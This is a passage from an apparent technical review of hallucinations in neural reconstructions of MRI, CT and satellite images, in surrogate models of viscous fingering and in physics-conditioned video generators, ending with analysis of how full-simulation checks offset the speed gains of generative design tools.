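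The diameter of the feasible set also limits how large a false detail can be. If a method's outputs are always realistic and consistent, the output and the truth both belong to the feasible set, so they can't be further apart than its diameter. A method that returns a single realistic image still can't rule out small false details, because at least one feasible image differs from its output by half the diameter or more. If that image is the truth, the difference is a false detail. Iagaru and colleagues prove this for consistent methods whose answers are nearly unique, and for methods whose output hardly changes with the noise. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, therefore doesn't protect against hallucination.

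"Unavoidable" refers here to the worst case. The theorem guarantees that the method would get some feasible image wrong, but that image may be very rare. If (2, 2) occurs a million times as often as (4, 0), a network that always returns (2, 2) will almost never be wrong. Iagaru and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about how common each image is, so their bounds can't give an error rate. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that returns several different reconstructions. If a generative model has learned both possibilities, it can return both (2, 2) and (4, 0), which shows the user that the data are consistent with either image.

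### Searching for images that the data cannot tell apart

Iagaru and colleagues turn the theory into two checks. The automatic one needs a collection of realistic images. It uses the forward model to compute the measurements each image would give, keeps the images that match the new measurement to within the noise, and finds the two that differ most. Half the distance between them is a lower bound on the worst-case error of any reconstruction method. A finite collection never contains every feasible image, so this distance is smaller than the true maximum, though it approaches it as the collection grows. If no image in the collection matches, the check gives no bound.

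The manual check tests one suspicious detail at a time and requires a linear forward model. To check whether the network has missed a cyst, a radiologist takes a cyst from another scan and removes the part that the scanner would detect. The radiologist then pastes the rest, which lies in the null space, into the reconstruction and blends the edges. In the two-pixel example, the detail (2, 0) becomes (1, −1), and adding it to (2, 2) gives (3, 1), which still sums to 4. If the edited scan looks realistic, the measurements can't rule out the cyst. If removing the detectable part has ruined the cyst, a real one would have shown up in the measurements, and any reconstruction consistent with them would have to include something like it.

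For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues used more than 16,500 brain slices from the public fastMRI collection and simulated a scan eight times faster than normal. They reconstructed the images with a U-Net, a widely used type of network that turns one image into another. The automatic check failed because even the two slices with the most similar measurements differed by more than noise could explain. The manual check worked better. The researchers added blood vessels to one scan, removed them from another, replaced the fluid-filled ventricle in the middle of a third and inserted a pineal cyst into a fourth. All four edited scans looked realistic, and the U-Net's reconstructions showed no sign of the edits. If the patient had had that cyst, the network would have left it out. A larger mass left a clear trace in the measurements, so a method whose images match the measurements could not have invented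 it.

For one edited detail, the researchers also repeated the reconstruction with ten different samples of noise. Within the region of interest, each result differed from the original reconstruction by an average of at most 0.000013 per pixel, and from the edited scan by at least 0.00125, about 94 times as much. If the edited scan had been the true one, the network would have made nearly the same error every time, and a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated reconstructions would have missed it.

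To test the bounds on many images, Iagaru and colleagues swapped the ventricle in 2,000 slices and kept the 1,686 pairs that met their similarity and consistency conditions. The U-Net's worst-case error was usually above the lower bound but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the computed diameter, as expected, since each feasible set contained only two images. The diameter therefore indicates how large false details might be but is not a safe upper limit.

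Satellite images suit the automatic check better because they can be cut into small patches. The researchers had only 179 pairs of images from Sentinel-2, a European Earth observation mission, but these gave more than 160,000 patches. Each fine patch holds 1,024 numbers and its coarse version holds 64, so close matches were common. A diffusion model that sharpened the images had errors near the theoretical minimum, which suggests that its outputs were close to the midpoint of the feasible set and avoided sharp detail. The manual check showed that the coarse data were not enough to determine whether certain buildings were in good repair, but were enough to establish that a group of houses was there, because attempts to remove the houses without changing the measurements only blurred them.

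The effect of noise is easier to isolate in smaller images. Iagaru and colleagues trained three networks to sharpen images of handwritten digits that had been shrunk from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels. One network was trained without noise, one with a little noise and one with more. The training data for all three contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on 100 test digits, which included digits missing from its training data. With more noise, hallucinations became more frequent and more severe, and one network turned a 4 into a 9. Gaps in the training data alone can't explain this difference, since all three networks had the same gaps.

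### False details in clinical MRI

A clinical study by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep learning product. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences (series of images taken with particular settings) contained new artifacts, commonly in the brainstem and the deep gray matter. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

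The 84.8% figure refers to artifacts, which are any features of the image that are not in the body. Many artifacts look nothing like disease, so the figure does not mean that most accelerated scans show false lesions. Hakim and colleagues call these features artifacts, while Iagaru and colleagues present them as hallucinations. More favorable results, such as those of *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025), don't contradict the finding, because a scan can have high overall quality and still contain a false detail. In *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, Haller et al. (2025) warn that very high acceleration can create false lesions or hide real ones. Comparing each fast scan with a slower one of the same patient would catch many of these errors, but would use up the time the fast scan saved.

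### Error bars from known cases

If the true images behind some past measurements are known, researchers can use a network's errors on those images to put error bars on its new outputs. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Suppose the sizes of a network's errors at one pixel are known for 99 calibration images. If a new image comes from the same source, its error at that pixel is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, so an interval extending that far on either side of the network's output contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

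*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, each measuring contrast at one place and scale. A false blob or edge is concentrated in a few coefficients, while noise is spread over all of them. If an artifact's errors have squares that sum to 100 and occupy only four coefficients, at least one coefficient is off by 5 or more. If errors with the same sum of squares were spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, each pixel would be off by only 0.1.

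For every coefficient, CHEM calculates how far the true value falls outside the interval. If the interval's radius is 0.3, an error of 0.5 scores 0.2 and an error of 0.2 scores 0. CHEM caps each score so that no single coefficient dominates, then averages the scores over all coefficients and test images. Because CHEM requires the true images, it can compare reconstruction methods on a test set but can't score a new scan.

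Average accuracy is a poor guide to false details. Li and colleagues tested CHEM, a score for such details, on galaxy images from the CANDELS survey, which they blurred and then restored with neural networks. A U-Net with 7.8 million parameters and Learnlets, a wavelet-like network with only 21,673, had similar mean squared errors, but Learnlets had a much better CHEM score. When they trained the U-Net beyond a certain point, its training loss kept falling while its CHEM score got worse. On photographs enlarged fourfold, the diffusion method DPS did well on squared error but worse on CHEM, especially on its worst images.

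However, CHEM can also miss a false detail that the network adds to every image. If a network always adds the same false spot, with an error of 0.5 in one coefficient, all the calibration errors for that coefficient are 0.5, so the interval widens to 0.5 and the score is zero. The theorem that links CHEM to the size of hallucinations excludes this case by assuming that the intervals stay narrow where the false details are. The score is therefore best at detecting large errors that are unusual for the network, and it should be read together with the width of the intervals.

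The conformal guarantee is also an average over the population of images. Suppose 5% of patients have tumors, and the intervals contain the true value for 14% of them and for 94% of the other patients. Coverage would still be 90% overall (0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90), so a radiologist can't conclude that a particular patient's interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In CHEM, the guarantee applies to each coefficient separately. Li and colleagues allow a failure rate of 1%, so in an image with 65,536 coefficients, about 655 could fall outside their intervals on average.

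### Confidence sets for tomography

Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, offer a guarantee for the particular object in the scanner. They use the physics of CT instead of a calibration set. For each ray, the expected photon count is

λ = I₀ exp(−c × sum of the absorption along the ray)

where I₀ is the intensity of the beam and c converts pixels into physical lengths. The actual count varies randomly around λ according to the Poisson distribution. One can therefore calculate how probable the recorded counts would be for any candidate image. The negative logarithm of that probability, L, is low for images that fit the data well.

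The scanner records one angle at a time. Before each new angle, a network reconstructs the image from the angles so far, and Gätzner and Kirschner calculate how well this reconstruction predicts the next counts. Adding up the negative log-probabilities of these predictions gives a threshold β. The confidence set contains every image with

L(x) ≤ β + ln(1/δ)

where δ is the accepted risk of error. For δ = 5%, the extra term is ln 20, or about 3. If the successive predictions add up to β = 500, the set excludes any image with L above 503.

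The method works because of a bound on the ratio between the probability that the predictions gave to the data and the data's probability under the true image. Because the predictions are made before the new counts arrive, the expected value of this ratio is always 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. The set excludes the true image only if the ratio exceeds 20, so the probability that it contains the true image at every step of the scan is at least 95%. This holds however poor the network's predictions are, but better predictions give a lower threshold and a smaller set.

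Coverage here means that if the same object were scanned many times, at least 95% of the scans would give sets that always contained the true image. A patient with an unusual tumor gets the same guarantee as anyone else. But the guarantee requires the forward model and the noise model to be right, whereas conformal prediction requires only that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

Gätzner and Kirschner tested the method on simulated scans of computer chips, composite materials and lungs, using 100 images of each and ten noise samples per image. For every reconstruction method, the true image fell outside the sets in no more than 5% of trials. At high beam intensity, the sets based on a diffusion model usually excluded a copy of a chip image rotated by only one degree. Sets based on filtered backprojection, the classical method, could not exclude rotations of more than four degrees.

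They then used the sets to check samples from the diffusion model, flagging any that fell outside. The flagged samples were further from the truth on average than the others, so the check does identify bad reconstructions. But Gätzner and Kirschner define a hallucination as a sample outside the set, and samples inside it can still contain false details. The set contains every image that fits the photon counts well enough, whether or not it is realistic. An image with a false detail that doesn't affect the counts therefore stays in the set, just as (4, 0) fits a sum of 4.

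More measurements reduce this problem. In these simulations, an image has 16,384 pixels. The first ten angles supply 1,280 counts, so the image can contain many details that the measurements don't reveal. All 200 angles supply 25,600 counts. Because the guarantee holds at every step, an operator could watch the set shrink and stop measuring when it is small enough for the purpose, without choosing the number of angles in advance.

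## What do hallucinations look like in models of physical systems?

A reconstructed scan has to match the data the scanner recorded. A model that predicts a flow usually has no measurements of that flow to match, so its user often has to judge the result mostly by how it looks. *AI models of unstable flow exhibit hallucination* (Wibawa and Jha, 2026) examines how such results go wrong, using a flow that is notoriously hard to predict.

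### Islands of the wrong fluid

When a thin fluid pushes a thick one through porous rock, the front between them breaks up into fingers. Water pumped in to drive out oil slips past it, and a cleaning agent injected into polluted ground misses pockets of the contaminant. This is called viscous fingering, and its standard equations are

u = −(k/μ(c))∇p,  ∇·u = 0  and  ∂c/∂t + u·∇c = D∇²c

Here c is the local share of thin fluid, u the velocity, p the pressure, k the permeability of the rock, μ the viscosity of the mixture and D the diffusion rate. According to the first equation, the flow is faster where the mixture is thinner. A small bulge of thin fluid therefore meets less resistance than its surroundings, draws in more of the flow and grows into a finger.

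The third equation describes how the fluids move and mix. At the center of a patch of thick fluid, c is at a local minimum. The slope of c is zero there, so the flow term vanishes and diffusion can only raise c. So an island of thick fluid can't form in fluid that is already thin, though fingers can merge around thick fluid and leave an island of it behind.

Wibawa and Jha ran direct numerical simulations, which resolve the fingers on a grid, at viscosity ratios (the thick fluid's viscosity divided by the thin fluid's) of 13, 28 and 55. They compared the results with the predictions of two established kinds of network. The first, a vision transformer, divides each map of c into patches and learns how the patches affect one another. The second combines an autoencoder, which compresses each map into a short code, with an LSTM, a sequence network that predicts how the code changes over time.

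Both models produced convincing fingers but also put fluid in impossible places. At a ratio of 55, the transformer's later maps had islands of thick fluid inside the region that the thin fluid had filled. The autoencoder model placed patches of thin fluid in the thick region at early times, before any finger had reached it. At a ratio of 28, one such patch briefly raised the concentration at the outlet.

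Other errors appear only when one compares several runs. Breakthrough, when thin fluid first reaches the outlet, should come sooner at higher viscosity ratios because the fingers grow faster. But the transformer predicted that the flow with the lowest ratio would break through first, and the autoencoder model predicted breakthrough times that hardly depended on the ratio.

Wibawa and Jha also built their own model, DeepFingers. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) errors of all three models, measured against the simulation.

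| Model | Mean concentration | Concentration at the outlet | Variance of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.0052 |
| Autoencoder with LSTM | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| DeepFingers | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0033 |

The error in mean concentration, in the first column, shows the problem most clearly. Thin fluid that enters the rock must either stay there or leave through the outlet, so the mean concentration depends only on how much has entered and how much has left. The transformer consistently underestimated it, and an error of 0.115 means that its predictions were missing enough thin fluid to fill more than a tenth of the pore space. The problem is much harder to see in the variance, which measures how unevenly the fluids are spread. The transformer's error in variance is only 1.6 times that of DeepFingers, compared with 28 times for the mean.

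### Is spectral bias the cause?

Wibawa and Jha blame spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns before fine ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. The networks fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had larger amplitudes.

A network can take much longer to learn fast waves than slow ones. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, trained a small network on four waves of equal height with 1, 3, 7 and 15 cycles. The 15-cycle wave took 158 times as many training steps as the 1-cycle wave. Theory predicts that training time grows roughly as the square of the frequency, which would make the ratio about 225.

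Missing fine detail hardly affects the usual error scores but can matter a lot physically. Suppose a network learns a wave of height 1 but misses a ripple of height 0.01 that oscillates 15 times as fast. The squared error is only 0.01% of the wave's square, but the ripple's slope is 15% of the wave's slope, and slopes determine friction, heat transfer and the rate of mixing. Chakraborty and Chen (2026) give a real example, air flowing around a wing section, in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* One of their surrogates had a lower error in velocity than the reference model but a substantially higher error in the energy of the velocity fluctuations.

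Spectral bias in this simple form and training on squared error should both cause blur, and the autoencoder model's finger tips were indeed too diffuse. Islands are harder to explain this way because they are extra features with sharp edges.

Wibawa and Jha's own analysis shows the same difficulty. They used wavelets to separate the maps into modes of different scales, and found the transformer's output too weak in mode 1 and too strong in modes 2 to 7. Missing fine detail alone wouldn't explain the surplus in those six modes, because it would leave the coarse scales about right and the fine ones too weak.

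*Multi-Scale Wavelet Transformers for Operator Learning of Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Groom and colleagues, 2026) describes spectral bias in a broader way that fits better, as either too little or too much fine structure. A network that learns a scale badly can err in either direction. Duraisamy observed too much fine structure in a surrogate that predicted each step of a chaotic one-dimensional equation from its own previous output. Averaged over each run, the surrogate's energy was off by 7% to 53% at the broadest scales. At the finest scales, its energy was tens of millions of times too high, because the true energy there is almost zero and the network never learned to produce values that low.

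The repairs provide only limited evidence about the cause, because each changed more than one thing. Wibawa and Jha improved the transformer with cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one set of inputs control how a network processes another. This suggests that the problem isn't inherent to transformers, but cross-attention changes much more than the balance between scales. DeepFingers differs from competing models in that it combines two types of network, has extra layers for preserving fine detail, and receives the viscosity ratio and the time step as explicit inputs. Having the ratio as an input could by itself help a model get the breakthrough times in the right order.

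Spectral bias also doesn't explain the breakthrough errors very well. Wibawa and Jha write that it dominates at high flow rates and viscosity ratios, but in both models the fingers grew too fast at a viscosity ratio of 13, where diffusion smooths the flow most. For the autoencoder model, they instead suggest that the compressed codes were too complicated for the LSTM to follow. Spectral bias probably contributes to the islands, but testing whether it causes them would require changing only the balance between scales in one model.

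### Hallucination or ordinary error?

Both faulty models are deterministic rather than generative, so one could object that "hallucination" is just a new name for ordinary surrogate error. Duraisamy points out that engineers have long known about many of the same problems in classical reduced models, which simplify a simulation without a neural network.

Wibawa and Jha reply, in effect, that these errors share more than a name with language-model hallucinations. In both cases the output looks right but breaks the rules of its subject, and they attribute both to built-in tendencies of the networks. They describe the topic as unexplored in scientific modeling, although Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, had already discussed hallucination in fields from protein folding to climate modeling. *NeuroForge* (2026), on surrogates for steady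 airflow, also uses the word this way and warns that for an unfamiliar shape the user can't distinguish a faithful prediction from a "confident hallucination".

Jha's own comments from about seven months earlier weaken the reply. In an interview with Harrison (2025) for *USC Research Harnesses AI to Predict and Understand Complex Fluid Mixing*, he said that conventional simulations of fingering also show patches of thick fluid where there should be none, purely from numerical error, and that an earlier AI model from his group had removed them. A plausible-looking patch of the wrong fluid can therefore come from a solver with no learned component, and nobody calls that a hallucination. The reference simulation also needs checking before anyone counts a disagreement against the network.

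The word is still useful for errors that a network introduces and that its user is likely to believe, but the difference between the two kinds of model matters for detection. A deterministic model produces the same islands in the same places every time it runs, so methods that look for differences between repeated samples don't work. An alternative is to vary the input slightly. Santosh Kini, a product manager for simulation software interviewed in *Catching Your AI's Hallucination* (Wong, 2026), advises suspicion when two very similar inputs give widely different results. That is good advice for a steady flow, but in viscous fingering a tiny change at the start can produce different fingers in the real flow, so the test would raise false alarms.

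### Videos that ignore the requested physics

The transformer's breakthrough times responded wrongly to a change in viscosity. Video generators have a similar problem with gravity, though unlike the transformer they draw random samples. In *PHYSWEEP*, a study from September, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three open models for videos of simple systems with a stated physical parameter, such as a ball thrown under a given gravity. A program tracked the ball and calculated the gravity from the curve of its path. This measurement works on videos from an ordinary simulator, where the calculated values rose one for one with the true ones.

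The gravity requested in the prompt had no detectable effect on the generated videos. In the model CogVideoX, the ball's acceleration depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. With one seed, the ball accelerated at about 11.4 m/s² whether the prompt specified 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another, it accelerated at about 7.1. Each path was smooth and closely fitted the law of falling bodies. The two values average 9.25, not far from the Earth's 9.8, so averaging over seeds could make the model look reasonable even though neither seed produced that value.

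Similarly, CogVideoX and a second model, DynamiCrafter, made bouncing balls rebound almost perfectly regardless of the bounciness given in the prompt. The third model, LTX-Video, mostly left the thrown ball hanging near its starting point, even when the prompt specified violent acceleration.

The evidence is limited. In 10 of the 18 combinations of model and parameter, the program could not extract usable motion from any clip. The other eight had enough data to test the seed's influence, and five of them clearly supported it. The scenes were also very plain, unlike most training videos, and newer models than those tested were available.

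*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last two points. In November, the team tested ten models on household scenes, such as a sliding book that knocks a can onto a shelf. Within each scene, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for simulated videos measured the same way. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error, but in one video it produced 11.8 m/s² when asked for the Moon's gravity, which is 1.62 m/s². The tests used a single seed throughout, so they confirm that the requested gravity has little or no effect but can't show whether the seed determines the value instead.

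They also tested pairs of conditions on either side of a tipping point, such as a slow book that should leave the can on the table and a fast one that should push it off. The best model got both outcomes right in at most 42% of the cases that could be judged. Training on 72,000 simulated videos reduced the errors in gravity, friction and speed, even for types of interaction that were not in the training set. Hansen and Wang also found that more suitable data helps world models.

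### Plausible but invalid

Image quality and physical correctness are separate properties, and an output can have either without the other. Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, use them as the two axes of a diagram. Learned plausibility is whatever the model's training rewards, such as realism or likelihood under the training data. Physical validity means that the output obeys the laws and hard limits of its field. For the masks that print circuit patterns onto chips, the four combinations look like this:

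| | Physically invalid | Physically valid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A familiar-looking mask with lines too narrow to print | A usable mask |
| **Implausible** | An obvious failure | An unfamiliar mask that would work |

Banad and Sharif describe generated layouts as "locally smooth and globally unmanufacturable". Each corner and line resembles those in real layouts, but some features may be too small to print or spaced at distances the manufacturing process can't handle. They write that a mask that is only 95% valid has to be scrapped, even though a photograph that is 95% realistic is still useful.

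The dangerous outputs are plausible but invalid. An engineer who screens designs by eye discards the implausible ones, so the bad designs that get through all look plausible. The same screening can discard unfamiliar designs that would have worked. Better training on the usual objective doesn't necessarily help, because that objective rewards resemblance to past designs, and bad designs are harder to spot when they look more convincing. A search for the best design can also exploit the model's mistakes and select a design that the model scores highly but that fails in a rigorous simulation.

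Banad and Sharif call this the dominant failure of current models, but they don't measure how many outputs fall into each category, and they acknowledge that the field has no standard benchmark for this. The diagram also leaves out the prompt. A ball that accelerates downward at 11.4 m/s² breaks no law of physics, and would be correct on a planet with somewhat stronger gravity. It is wrong only because the prompt specified something else. A check on a flow or a video therefore has to cover the specified conditions as well as the general laws.

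### Why people miss these errors

People judge a picture mostly by its local patterns, which generative models tend to get right. The errors are often in totals and comparisons. A concentration map in the fingering study has 64 × 128 cells, and a viewer can't add up 8,192 shades by eye to see whether a tenth of the fluid is missing. A program can compute the total, which is why conservation checks are attractive. Differences in timing are just as hard to see. A ball dropped from one meter lands after 0.45 seconds on Earth, 0.42 seconds if gravitational acceleration is 11.4 m/s², and 0.53 seconds if it is 7.1 m/s².

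In *Watching Physics*, Holthusen, Linka and Kuhl (2026) used OpenAI's video model Sora to generate videos of a rubber block being compressed and a drink can being crushed. The strain they measured on the surface of the generated rubber at first agreed closely with a finite element simulation. As the compression increased, the surface texture began to change from frame to frame, and they could no longer follow individual points, although the overall shape still looked right. The can buckled and folded convincingly, but whether it collapses at a given load depends on stresses inside the metal, which the video doesn't contain.

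Viewers also need something to compare a simulation with. *Perceptual Evaluation of Liquid Simulation Methods* (Um, Hu and Thuerey, 2017) collected 48,800 votes from 557 people who compared pairs of simulated splashes. When viewers could see a video of the real experiment, they ranked six simulations almost the same way whether the water looked opaque or transparent (a correlation of 0.97). Without the video, the two rankings were unrelated (−0.01), so the way the water was drawn changed which simulations people preferred. Rankings made without the video were more stable when the scene changed but the drawing style stayed the same (0.84). Each ranking covered only six simulations, all of them conventional, but the results suggest that people who have never seen the true flow judge a simulation partly by its appearance.

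Automated judges can be even less reliable. Khanbayov and Kurban had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rate the plausibility of 630 generated clips from 1 to 5. Its ratings were unrelated to how well the motion fitted a physical law. It gave a 5 to a clip in which the moving object dissolved into noise and a 1 to a clip of a clean fall. Standard similarity scores also failed in tests by Li and colleagues, where repeating a video's first frame scored better than all ten models on three such measures.

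The engineers Wong interviewed say that recognizing a hallucination usually takes someone who knows roughly what the result should look like. One of them recommends comparing the model with the standard benchmarks used to validate solvers. But a benchmark covers a known case, and engineers want surrogates mainly for shapes and conditions that nobody has simulated. Jha recalls that one of his fingering simulations took two months, so even a specialist may have seen few correct answers for such a flow.

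## Why does checking by full simulation cancel the gain in speed?

An engineer who has never seen the correct flow can still check the model's output against a full simulation, but running it uses up the time the model saved.

### The cost of a verified design

Let g be the time a model takes to generate a design, s the time to simulate it, and p the share of generated designs that turn out to do what the engineer asked. Every attempt takes g + s, and one valid design takes 1/p attempts on average. A verified design therefore costs

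(g + s)/p

If a quarter of the designs are valid, for example, an engineer needs four attempts on average to get a valid one. A faster generator shortens only the generation step, so each attempt still takes at least as long as one simulation.

*Algebraic Language Models for Inverse Design of Metamaterials via Diffusion Transformers* (Zheng, Kumar and Kochmann, 2025) reports how long it takes to generate a design and to simulate it. The diffusion model designs metamaterials, whose mechanical properties come from a finely repeated structure, in this case a thin curved shell. The user specifies how the stress should change as the material is compressed by up to 30%, and the model generates an equation for the shell's shape in about 0.2 seconds. A finite element simulation of the shell, including buckling and contact between its walls, takes about 5 minutes. Generation is 1,500 times faster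 than simulation, but generating a design and checking it takes 300.2 seconds, compared with 300 for the simulation alone, so even an instantaneous generator would reduce the total by less than 0.1%.

Whether generating and checking is still faster depends on the method the engineer would otherwise have used. Suppose the older method needs m simulations to find a design, and so takes m × s. When g is small, generating and checking is then faster by a factor of about m × p.

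A surrogate that predicts the result of a single simulation has m = 1, and p can't exceed 1, so checking every prediction by simulation leaves no gain in speed. Someone who has run the simulation already has the flow and doesn't need the generated one. For a design generator, m can be large, because conventional optimization repeatedly simulates and adjusts a part. Kim and colleagues ran 60 such rounds on each of their engine brackets. If conventional optimization takes 60 rounds and half of the generated designs are valid, generating and checking is still about 30 times faster, entirely because it needs fewer simulations.

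The training data also required simulations. Zheng and colleagues simulated 23,534 shells, which took about 10 days on 12 processor cores, and then trained the model for 60 hours. If the model saves 100 simulations per target, it has to be used for about 235 targets to make up for the simulations in its training set.

### Which hit rate?

Zheng and colleagues report that 3.2% of random equations in their design space are valid, compared with 74% of the equations their model generates. If these figures were used as p, a verified design would take 2.6 hours by random search and 6.8 minutes with the model, a 23-fold gain in speed.

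But "valid" here means only that the equation describes one connected surface that repeats in all three directions. A program tests this on a grid first, so only equations that pass need the five-minute simulation. If v is the share that pass, p is the share of those that meet the mechanical target, and the test takes negligible time, the average time to find a shell that meets the target is (g/v + s)/p. Raising v to 74% reduces g/v, the generation time per valid equation, to 0.27 seconds, which is tiny compared with the simulation time s of 300 seconds.

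Zheng and colleagues requested 100 designs for each of two target stress curves, then simulated every connected and distinct design to see how well it met its target.

| Target curve | Designs simulated | Mean error | Lowest error | Closest design in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | 98 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Softening, then hardening | 38 | 9.6% | 4.6% | 7.7% |

The median errors were 6.4% and 9.9%, so most of the generated designs were worse than one an engineer could have looked up without any new simulation. Finding the best of the 98 took about eight hours of computing. The model was more useful for curves unlike any in its training data. For two of these, the closest stored designs were off by 22.1% and 24.1%, while the model found designs with errors of 7.2% and 7.0%. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often a random connected shell would have done as well,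 so the improvement in p for a mechanical target is unknown.

### Why the kind of output matters

Checking a proposed solution usually takes much less work than finding one. Substituting x = 2 into x³ + x = 10 confirms that it is a solution, but finding the 2 takes some searching. A field generator's output is also a proposed solution, so it can be partly checked without a full simulation. Jung and colleagues could compute the divergence of a generated airflow map in one pass over the grid, instead of running a simulation for 750 seconds or more. A small divergence doesn't prove that the flow is right, however.

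A design generator supplies the equation without a proposed solution. For a part that deforms only slightly, finite element analysis solves

K(x)u = f

where x is the shape, K(x) its stiffness matrix, f the load and u the displacement at every point. Given both x and u, a program can calculate K(x)u − f with one multiplication and see whether the result is zero. A generated bracket comes with x alone. Someone has to solve for u before there is anything to insert, and solving for u is the simulation. The shells are harder still, because buckling and contact change the equations as the material deforms.

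A surrogate model can predict the design's performance in place of a full simulation. The check is then fast, but only as accurate as the surrogate.

### A benchmark that surrogates judged

*How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, January 2026) compares four methods for designing a gas turbine combustor. Each design consists of six numbers, such as the number of fuel injection holes and the diameter of the tube where fuel and air mix. The user specifies three results: how unevenly the fuel and air are mixed (which affects nitrogen oxide emissions), the pressure loss, and the growth rate of acoustic oscillations that can make combustion unstable.

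Simulating one design takes about 96 core hours, or four days on one processor core. The researchers had 1,295 simulated designs, or about 124,000 core hours of simulation. Their accuracy test involved 28,000 new designs (1,000 targets for each combination of four methods and seven training set sizes). Simulating all of those would have taken 2.7 million core hours, or about 300 years on one core. A second test, which measured how varied the designs were, involved another 540,000 designs.

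They instead trained three small networks, one for each result, on 1,000 of the simulated designs and used these surrogates to evaluate the four methods. The comparison is fair in one sense, since the same surrogates also labeled the designs on which every method trained. Flow matching had the lowest error in 20 of the 21 combinations of training set and result. But the ranking shows which method best inverts the surrogates, and the surrogates are less accurate than flow matching appears to be. The table gives average errors for methods trained on 100,000 designs.

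| Result | Surrogate's error against simulation | Flow matching, judged by the surrogate | Next best method, judged by the surrogate | Apparent lead | Likely lead against simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven mixing | 0.0131 | 0.0029 | 0.0174 | 6.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Pressure loss | 0.00014 | 0.00004 | 0.00022 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Growth rate | 0.0251 | 0.0087 | 0.0274 | 3.1 times | 1.4 times |

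The last column is a rough estimate. It treats each method's error and the surrogate's error as independent and combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For uneven mixing, this gives 0.0134 for flow matching and 0.0218 for the runner-up. Flow matching probably still has the lower error, but by a much smaller margin. The estimate also assumes that the surrogates are as accurate on generated designs as they were on the 295 simulated designs set aside for testing.

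Flow matching's error in mixing fell from 0.0118 with 1,000 training designs to 0.0029 with 100,000. But the labels come from a surrogate based on only 1,000 real simulations, so the other 99,000 designs taught the model more about the surrogate without adding information about the combustor.

Simulating 80 designs, 20 chosen at random from each method, would have taken 7,680 core hours, about 6% of the computing time used for the original data set, and would have exposed any large discrepancy. Even a spot check of that size is impractical for some problems. Jha recalls that one of his fingering simulations took two months, and 80 runs of that length, one after another, would take 13 years.

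### Simulating only a shortlist

Engineers often need just one good design, so they can generate many candidates, rank them with a fast surrogate model and simulate only the best. Chemists do the same when they screen generated crystals before running density functional theory calculations.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) carefully tested this approach in *A Query-Time Framework for Transient 2D Pore-Scale Flow Prediction and Generative Design*, published in August. They tried to generate two-dimensional porous structures with a given porosity (the share of open space), permeability (how easily fluid passes through) and tortuosity (how winding its path is). For each of 18 targets, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN) each generated 256 structures, or 9,216 in total. A GAN learns by competing against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real data. A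 program removed structures with no open path from one side to the other (2% of the GAN's and 45% of the diffusion model's), and a surrogate then predicted the flow through the rest.

For each target and generator, the researchers simulated the six structures that the surrogate ranked best and, as a control, up to six others picked at random. A design succeeded if its porosity was within 0.03 of the target, its permeability within 20% and its tortuosity within 10%. The counts and times below are calculated from their reported rates and average run times.

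| Generator and selection | Simulations | Successes | Computing time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, shortlisted | 108 | 73 | 33 seconds |
| GAN, random | 108 | 23 | 97 seconds |
| Diffusion, shortlisted | 108 | 11 | 208 seconds |
| Diffusion, random | 105 | 1 | about 1,400 seconds |

Generating and screening a candidate took 0.05 to 0.19 seconds, while each simulation took 13 to 21 seconds. The shortlist cut the time needed per successful GAN design to about a third. The saving looks larger for the diffusion model, but it is based on a single success among the random picks.

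The solver was still needed to check the designs that the surrogate ranked best. Of the top 108 GAN designs, 35 missed the target or failed the solver's quality checks. So did 97 of the diffusion model's top 108, because that model produced few good candidates for the surrogate to rank.

Choosing a surrogate for the ranking is also difficult, because a low average error across the flow field is not enough to ensure that it picks good designs. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a surrogate on a fixed library of 764 structures. The version with the lower average error picked a successful structure for 10 of the 18 targets, and the other version did so for 15. The second version had extra training to get the total flow at the inlet and outlet right, and permeability depends on that total. With only 18 targets, the difference could be partly luck.

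### Running the solver during generation

A model can also use the solver while generating. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (Liang, Frei and colleagues, 2026) does this for circuit boards 8 millimeters square, whose metal pattern determines how they transmit and reflect radio signals. The user specifies the response at 51 frequencies between 1 and 20 gigahertz, and a diffusion model generates a pattern.

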